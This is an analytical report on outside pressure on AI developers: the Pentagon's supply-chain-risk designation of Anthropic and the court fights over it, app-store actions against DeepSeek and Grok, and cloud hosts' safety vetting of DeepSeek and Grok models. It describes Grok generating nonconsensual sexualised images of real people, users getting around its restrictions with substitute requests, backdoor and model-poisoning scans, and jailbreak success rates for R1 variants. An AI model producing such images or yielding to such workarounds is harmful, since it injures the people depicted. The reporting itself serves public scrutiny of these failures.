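In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

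The first reason is mostly about what the model can do, so better models and tests could in principle remove it. A more reliable model might strengthen the second, which is largely about what governments should be allowed to do.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept it. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. According to Anthropic's undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or insecure. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

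### From the ultimatum to the exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and said it was trying to dictate how the military fights.

About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which has military contracts, from offering Claude even to customers with no connection to the military.

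Among civilian agencies, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi the same day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. A State Department message attributed the change to the president ("per POTUS"). These agencies were following an order, so their decisions are not independent evidence about Claude. GSA's draft AI clause later required that models be available for "any lawful Government purpose".

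On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. The main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

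But Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic on March 4, the day the company received its notice. In an email to Amodei that day about the latest draft contract, he wrote, "I think we are very close here." It would be odd for the Pentagon to seek a new contract with a company it believed would sabotage its systems.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first law is a provision that Congress passed in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems. The second is the 2018 Act used for the DeepSeek order, but Hegseth used a part of it that lets a department exclude a supplier from its own purchases without a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council.

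Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. The administration then cleared civilian agencies to use Claude again, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

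The courts later reached opposite results.

| | 2010 provision | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
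| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | A harmful error | Any error was harmless, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond |

The difference between the definitions matters because a company that openly limits how customers may use its product is hard to describe as an adversary who subverts a system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as having "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that under the broader one, the answer "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

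The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Judges usually defer to the government's security judgments, but Judge Lin thought the written justification was too weak to deserve deference.

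On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not decided on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20. The other case may also continue, since Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal.

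Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts. After the April ruling, MeriTalk explained that defence contractors can't use Claude on Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and that other agencies may buy it. In September, officials expected to have all classified work moved off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

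### The Pentagon's case

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights. A company that sells aircraft, for example, doesn't choose their targets. If every AI supplier added its own prohibitions, officers would have to know which uses each supplier prohibited before using its model, and might have to ask a lawyer while under fire whether a drone counted as "autonomous".

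Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. That would give the company a part in the decision even if it always said yes. Michael was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

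Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses.

Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to respond to that uncertainty by buying from someone else. But other contractors had built Claude into their own products, and ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed it from them. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this and said Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of spending time and money examining every contractor's use of Claude.

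### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's supporters answer that the Pentagon knew about the two limits when it signed the 2025 agreement. Anthropic had stated them openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought the 2018 Act covered intentional subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

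The fear of sabotage also fits poorly with how Claude works. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, or change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. To alter Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

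The government's actions also support Anthropic's position. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger three days later. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it.

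Many outsiders sided with Anthropic. The Clearinghouse lists briefs from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google, who would gain commercially if Anthropic lost. After the September ruling, 17 former officials warned that it would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Anthropic claims in its petition that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

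The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason for Hegseth's February announcement, under which a company could have lost its military work for using Claude on something unrelated, such as writing advertisements.

### Limits on use and the safety of the model

Limiting how a model may be used is different from making the model safe, though people often describe the dispute as one about AI safety. Judge Lin's order describes three kinds of protection in the ordinary commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and users agree not to do certain things.

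Claude Gov has a weaker version of the second protection. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The third protection is only a promise. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical means to stop it and might never have found out.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about that promise. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The exclusion is therefore not evidence of how well Claude resists jailbreaks or whether it hides its mistakes. A developer could accept every lawful use and still train its model to refuse requests from criminals, or ban autonomous weapons in its contract and still sell an agent that obeys any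 attacker.

Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, a supplier can create a supply chain risk by manipulating a product to "deny" some function, even for good reasons, and training counts as a way of shaping what Claude will do. A developer might train its next model to refuse to write malicious code because criminals keep asking for it. If a military team then couldn't use the model to test its own network, the Pentagon might be able to call the refusal a supply chain risk, though the court didn't decide such a case.

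*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, calls the decision troubling because it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and that Congress's words point to a narrower set of threats.

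Under the lifting test, Anthropic's exclusion was clearly over a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that the company could have avoided exclusion by accepting the term, and Michael's email suggests that an agreement might have ended the exclusion even in March. Better safety test results would not have helped, because the Pentagon had no complaint about the earlier ones. The lifting test does not apply to xAI, because its poor record did not lead to an exclusion.

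### The signal to challengers

A challenger that wants military customers could reasonably conclude that its terms of use matter more than its safety record. If it had revenue of $500 million and earned a tenth of that from defence work, keeping a limit the Pentagon dislikes would put $50 million a year at risk. Judging by xAI's experience, a bad grade in a public index would probably put much less at risk. Judge Henderson similarly said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

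Anthropic could afford to refuse because the entire agreement, at most $200 million over two years, was worth little more than one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The greater danger was losing other customers. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A young company with a few large customers might not survive a similar loss. Lawyers at Blank Rome have since advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

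OpenAI's deal makes the signal less clear. Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said that the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to maintain these limits. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. If OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon objected less to limits than to a supplier having the final word on them, but if Amodei was right, the Pentagon got the agreement it wanted without accepting real limits.

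Politics could explain much of the difference in how agencies treated xAI and Anthropic. Trump attacked Anthropic as left-wing, and Amodei had publicly supported AI regulation, while Musk had spent heavily on Trump's election and worked in his administration. But Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025, weeks before xAI's Pentagon award, so friendship alone explains the award poorly.

Price seems less important. Anthropic offered its models to agencies for $1 in August 2025, only 58 cents more than xAI's price of 42 cents. Capability doesn't explain Anthropic's exclusion well either, since Hegseth had praised Claude three days earlier. But capability may explain why other parts of the government wanted Mythos so soon after the president had told them to stop using Anthropic's technology.

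With only two companies, nobody can separate the effect of Anthropic's limits from the effect of its politics. A better comparison would include a developer the administration liked that refused the same contract term, or one that accepted the term and then failed a safety test the Pentagon cared about. GSA's review of Grok comes closest to the second case, but it was another agency's test, and the Pentagon went ahead with Grok anyway.

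## App stores

Device bans cost DeepSeek few sales, but Apple and Google have more leverage over the makers of consumer chatbots because most people install phone apps from the App Store or Google Play. Privacy authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany have acted against DeepSeek's app, and in January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their stores after it edited photographs to remove people's clothes.

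### How apps get in and how they come out

A developer submits an app to Apple with a description of its features and a working login so that reviewers can try everything. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app, and the company also scans each one for malware. If Apple rejects an app, the developer can change and resubmit it, or appeal. Apple also reviews updates. It can later remove an app or expel the developer from its developer programme, which takes down all the developer's apps. An expelled developer may submit a written plan of improvements, and Apple may restore the account after confirming the changes. Google Play works in much the same way.

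App store reviewers examine the app, but a chatbot's model usually runs on the developer's servers. xAI can replace the model behind Grok without sending Apple a new version of the app. A reviewer can check that the app has a button for reporting offensive answers, but learns little about how the model will answer later.

Some developers exploit this gap. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many of which posed as language tutors or workout coaches. Once downloaded, the app sent details such as the user's location and language to its server, which determined whether the user saw the harmless version or one that made explicit images from uploaded photos. Users who came through certain adverts were apparently more likely to get the explicit version, which a reviewer might never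 see. Tsai concludes that Apple can police this kind of deception only after the fact.

### The rules that touch AI

| Subject | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Apps that offer chatbots need a filter for "objectionable material", a way to report content and a way to block abusive users | AI apps must prevent "the generation of Restricted Content", such as child exploitation, and let users report offensive content inside the app |
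| Sexual content | No "overtly sexual or pornographic material" | No sexual content, and no tools for undressing people in photos |
| Privacy | Developers must disclose any sharing of personal data, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first | General rules on disclosure and consent |
| Safety testing | Developers should test for "crashes and bugs" | Google advises developers to test their AI models |

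Apple's reviewers enforce the rule on outside AI services. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains of repeated rejections. Apple had said the app didn't explain what data it sent to an AI service, name the recipient or ask the user's permission.

Neither store has a rule on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Apple has a more general rule against apps that encourage crime or the reckless use of weapons, so a chatbot that offered bomb recipes unprompted would break it. But Apple sets no limit on how often a chatbot may comply with dangerous requests, and developers don't have to submit a safety framework or test results to get an app listed. Apple revised its rules in June and October 2026 without adding such a requirement.

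In its guidance for AI apps, Google (2024) tells developers to test their models thoroughly and document the tests, because it might ask to see them. Google could use this to question a developer with a weak safety record, but it doesn't specify what test results would keep an app out of the store.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. The company had 20 days to answer. By the next day, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy. Neither Apple nor Google said at the time whether it had removed the app or DeepSeek had withdrawn it.

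DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer "completely insufficient" and on January 30 ordered DeepSeek, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to stop processing Italian users' data. People who had already installed the app could still use it, at least at first.

The Garante had issued the same kind of order against an American company, OpenAI, in 2023. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to training on their data. DeepSeek could probably have done the same if it had accepted that the GDPR applied to it.

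DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission began its inquiry at the end of January 2025, and DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. On February 15, on the commission's advice, DeepSeek suspended new downloads from both app stores. Existing users kept the app, and the website stayed open.

The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek had also passed on what users typed to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the typed text on April 10. It also published a privacy policy in Korean, let users opt out of training on their prompts, and added an age check. The app returned to the stores on April 28, about ten weeks after it left.

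The Korean case is the clearest example of a developer changing its conduct to get back into the app stores. But the changes all concerned data handling and children's access. The commission didn't ask DeepSeek to make its model refuse dangerous requests more often.

### The Berlin notice

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps in Germany, stop transferring personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did not comply, according to a press release by the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025), and on June 27 Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

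Kamp's complaint rested on Article 46 of the GDPR. JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) explains that a company sending personal data to a country outside the regulation must provide legally binding safeguards. According to The Spokesman-Review, Kamp said that Chinese authorities had "far-reaching rights" to the data and that users had no effective legal remedies in China.

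According to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*, blocking an app over GDPR breaches would be new, because such breaches normally lead to fines. A fine may be hard to collect from a company in Hangzhou, which could explain why Kamp turned to the stores. She used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform must review the report carefully and in good time, but it doesn't have to agree.

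Kamp could not use Article 16 to force the stores to act, although JURIST's headline calls the notice an order. A platform that ignores a notice can lose its legal protection for what it hosts, but only if a diligent company could recognise the content as illegal without a detailed legal examination. Illegality is much harder to recognise in a transfer of data between two legal systems than in a stolen photo. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices could leave Apple and Google to judge complex privacy disputes, and that an app might become "illegal" in one EU country but stay acceptable in another.

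Neither store appears to have announced a decision on the notice. If the stores take no action, they give DeepSeek no reason to change how it handles German users' data.

### Grok undresses people

In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok a feature for editing images and videos. X users soon found that Grok would undress people in photos on request and post the results. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes millions of sexualised images, mainly of women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Elon Musk at first responded by laughing at the images.

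Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026) reports that on January 9, 2026, three Democratic senators told Apple and Google that they "must remove these apps from the app stores" until X had dealt with the violations. The senators also accused the stores of a double standard, pointing out in Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* that both had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

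Some governments acted faster than the stores. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines soon followed. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on January 12, California's attorney general on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26.

xAI made its first change on January 9, when it limited image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. People could still make the images free of charge in the separate Grok app. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that it would block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally on February 1.

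### What Apple did in private

Both stores kept X and Grok available throughout, and Apple said little publicly. Its private response emerged in April, when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to the senators. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* summarises the letter. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its rules, and told their developers to submit plans for better moderation. It then judged that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but rejected an update to Grok and warned that it might remove the app. After more changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

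Accounts differ on how many submissions Grok needed to pass Apple's review. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that it passed on the second, while 9to5Mac describes two rejections. All the accounts rely on Apple's letter to the senators, and Apple had a reason to tell them it had been strict. Google doesn't appear to have given a similar account of its actions.

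Apple's threat probably had some effect, since xAI needed Apple to approve its updates and kept changing Grok until Apple did. But several governments were also pressing xAI. The January 14 restrictions followed two national blocks and came on the day California opened its investigation. The public record doesn't show which changes xAI made for Apple.

### Whether the fix worked

Reuters reporters tested Grok in January by uploading photos of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round later that month. The sets were small and the prompts differed, so the drop could be partly chance.

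By April the number of images on X had fallen significantly, but NBC News still found dozens of cases from the previous month. Some users got around the restrictions by asking for towels or tight costumes instead of nudity. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some disappeared after WIRED asked about them. Canada's privacy commissioner said he had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that people were also openly sharing guides to getting past the limits.

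xAI had therefore reduced the harm a good deal without ending it, and Apple had accepted "substantially improved" as enough. The company now faces a larger bill from the courts. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok, according to InternetUA. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. SpaceX answered that offenders had broken its terms and worked around its protections, and that it had tightened them promptly.

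Apple has since written its treatment of Grok into its rules. *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (MacRumors, 2026) quotes a passage from June under which Apple asks a developer to remove forbidden content and submit a plan. If the response is poor, Apple may remove the app "until you can demonstrate improvements". In October, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that create intimate images of people without their consent (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules to ensure it doesn't offer AI nudify*).

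### What each developer had to change

| Case | Ground | Speed | Result in the stores | What would end the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data handling | One day after the Garante's questions | App disappeared | Accepting EU privacy law and answering the Garante |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Data handling | About two weeks after the inquiry began | No new downloads for ten weeks | Changes to data handling, which DeepSeek made |
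| DeepSeek, Germany | Data transfers to China | Notice 52 days after the first request | No known removal | Legal safeguards for the transfers, or an end to them |
| Grok, Apple | Sexualised images of real people | Threat within weeks of the scandal | App stayed, Apple rejected at least one update | Better safeguards |

Unlike the bans on DeepSeek, Apple's threat against Grok ended when the developer improved its safeguards. It is an example of pressure that depends on how a model behaves. But Apple didn't publish the standard it used to judge the improvement, so other developers can't tell how many harmful images would be too many.

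DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores in Italy within a day over unanswered questions, while Grok stayed available during a surge of illegal images. The difference in speed looks bad for the stores, but it is partly explained by who made the decision. DeepSeek suspended its own downloads in South Korea and may have done the same in Italy, so neither case proves that a store will quickly remove a popular chatbot against its developer's wishes.

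Smaller developers seem to get less patience. Phillip Shoemaker, Apple's former head of app review, describes an AI photo developer who received a termination notice that named no app, date or screenshot, so the developer couldn't know what to fix. In another forum post, *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a developer facing expulsion says it tried to satisfy Apple by adding filters for public figures, raising its safety thresholds, dropping Grok and moving all its AI generation to Google's Gemini. xAI thus lost a business customer through Apple's pressure on an app maker, which had a choice of models and dropped the one it thought might get it expelled. One post can't show how often this happens.

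### Ways around the stores

Removing an app from a store stops new installations only from that store. In tests, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that nudify apps kept working on phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, 2026). Anyone with a browser can also open DeepSeek's or Grok's website. Android users can install apps from outside Google Play, and iPhone users in the EU and Japan can use other app marketplaces.

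App developers can still use the model through its API in an app with a different name. If the weights are public, as DeepSeek's are, they can run the model themselves. App store reviewers usually can't tell which model an app uses.

Removal from app stores works best against a developer that sells subscriptions to consumers through its phone app. When DeepSeek's free app disappeared from app stores in Italy, the company lost users and attention but little direct revenue. xAI had more to lose. However, many people were using Grok through X, and banning both the Grok and X apps from iPhones would have left their websites available.

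### The stores' own interests

Apple and Google take a share of many in-app purchases, at a standard rate of up to 30%. The Tech Transparency Project found 135 nudify apps that test accounts for a 13-year-old could download, with $3.9 billion in combined revenue. If this figure counts what customers paid and the stores took between 15% and 30%, their share was roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads, so the list probably includes general photo and video editors that most people use for other purposes. The stores also earn money from advertising, and Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reports that they ran adverts for nudify apps.

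Publicity has sometimes led the stores to act despite this income. Apple announced its October rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment, and Google suspended apps that the group had reported. Grok was still in both stores on December 3, when Jenna Sherman of the advocacy group UltraViolet called on state attorneys general to act against the stores. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly gives the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's own revenue, but Sherman makes a fair point that the stores profit from apps they are supposed to police.

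The stores' owners also compete with the developers they judge. Google sells Gemini, and Apple has its own assistant, Siri, and has built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Musk accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store and called it an "unequivocal antitrust violation". xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month. Removing Grok in January would have given xAI another argument in court, which may be one reason Apple made its threat in private.

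## Cloud platforms and model hosts

A cloud company that sells access to a model normally runs it on its own servers, so it can test the model before listing it, filter its inputs and outputs, and stop selling it. Apple's reviewers, by contrast, usually can't tell which model an app uses. Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), Amazon Bedrock and Google's Model Garden are catalogues that sell models from many developers. All three have offered DeepSeek's models, and Microsoft and Amazon also sell Grok.

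### Who runs the model and who answers for it

A business that picks a model from a cloud catalogue sends its prompts to the cloud company and usually pays for each use. Microsoft said in 2025 that it hosted the models itself, with no connection to their developers while they ran, and did not share customers' prompts with the developers. Amazon also normally keeps developers out of the accounts in which it runs their models. There are exceptions, so buyers still need to check each model. For example, when Microsoft began selling Anthropic's Claude in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's systems.

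Hugging Face is mainly a site for downloading models, though it also offers paid hosting. A company that downloads a model has to arrange its own computing power and add its own filters.

| Route to the customer | Who runs the model | Who receives the prompts | Who can add filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer and customer |
| Cloud catalogue | Usually the cloud company | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company and customer |
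| Download from a repository | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Microsoft sells some models directly, which means it bills for them, supports them and covers them with its service agreements. The others it offers come from "partners and community". According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, the company evaluates the models it sells directly against its own standards for responsible AI, but not the others, which include Anthropic's models and those from Hugging Face.

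Microsoft has evaluated models from DeepSeek and xAI, which both received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, but not models from Anthropic, which came first. A buyer who sees a warning on Grok and none on Claude therefore can't conclude that Claude did better in Microsoft's evaluation.

Microsoft tells customers to do their own safety evaluations. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on a model from Microsoft's catalogue and the assistant insults a claimant, the claimant would complain to the insurer. Microsoft could point to its warnings, and the developer may never have dealt with the insurer. Who finally pays would depend on the contracts and local law.

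### What the hosts check

Before releasing its most prominent models, Microsoft scans them for malware, known security vulnerabilities, backdoors such as hidden network calls, and signs of tampering. For DeepSeek's R1, its experts also examined the source code, and a red team (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) attacked the model. Microsoft concedes that no scan can detect every malicious action, and it advises customers to base their trust in a model mainly on what they think of its developer.

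A clean scan for malicious code reveals little about how a model will behave. Such scans miss hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls "model poisoning". Microsoft's researchers have developed a scanner that detects some poisoned models, but it can't rule out every kind of poisoning.

Google scans the files of models from its featured partners to confirm that they are authentic. For models from Hugging Face, it relies on that site's scans for malware and leaked passwords. Google blocks deployment of models that Hugging Face marks as unsafe, but only labels those marked as suspicious. Hugging Face's content policy forbids material such as malware and sexual content involving children, but developers can upload a model without submitting any safety test results.

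Microsoft also tests how models behave, and in June 2025 it began publishing safety rankings and a chart that plots each model's safety against its quality (Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*). The rankings draw on public tests of harmful requests, toxic language and knowledge useful for making weapons. Verdict's *Microsoft AI safety ranking*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Microsoft wanted customers to trust a catalogue that included models from companies such as xAI. Customers could already compare models by quality, cost and speed, and the rankings added safety. A low ranking does not keep a model out of the catalogue, as Microsoft's treatment of DeepSeek and Grok shows.

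### DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's app

Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue on January 29, 2025, while many companies were blocking DeepSeek's website. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* said that R1 had been through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". A content filter was on by default, though customers could opt out. Two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) was advertising security products that could protect a customer's R1 applications and control employees' use of DeepSeek's own app.

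Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app and had kept it out of its app store. A Reuters report by Alper quotes his two reasons, "data going back to China" and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Hosting R1 on Microsoft's servers addressed the first concern but not the second, because the model's political slant is in its weights.

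Smith said that Microsoft had changed the model "to remove the harmful side effects", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. He was probably referring to MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that Microsoft had retrained and released the month before. Microsoft sold it as a separate product, so customers who chose the ordinary R1 did not get these changes.

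Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the company retrained R1 with about 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset and about 350,000 of its own examples, in several languages, on topics where R1 was biased. Microsoft then compared the retrained model with the original and with R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version.

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
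| Harmful requests that succeeded, all types | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Chemical and biological requests that succeeded | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime requests that succeeded | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1 answered almost every censored question but was no better than the original at refusing harmful requests. Political censorship and weak safeguards are therefore separate faults, and a company has to fix each deliberately. Microsoft improved both without losing much of R1's general ability, which suggests DeepSeek could have done the same.

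The overall figure overstates the safety gain. The test had only 320 requests, and about half of the improvement came from MAI-DS-R1 refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The model still complied with more than a third of the cybercrime requests.

Microsoft continued to sell DeepSeek's unmodified models, with warnings. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), the catalogue entry for an updated R1, calls the model "less aligned" than others, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It also warns that the model's visible reasoning may be more harmful than its final answer, and suggests hiding the reasoning. Microsoft's entries for two later models, *DeepSeek V3.1* and *DeepSeek V3.2*, give almost the same warning. The V3.2 entry adds that the provider had supplied no information about its safety techniques.

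DeepSeek thus stayed in the catalogue through three further releases, though its description did not improve. In November 2026, a month after the DHS order became public, Microsoft was still selling DeepSeek's V4 Pro directly. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026), does not appear to repeat the warning. V4 may have done better in the tests, or Microsoft may have changed what it includes in these entries.

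### Grok after the safety review

Grok 4 is the best-known case in which poor test results apparently delayed a model's launch on a cloud platform. xAI released it on July 9, 2025, a day after the Grok chatbot posted praise of Hitler. Microsoft often offers new OpenAI models on the day they come out, but it spent July red-teaming Grok 4. An unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft prepared a private preview for a limited group of customers instead of a full launch.

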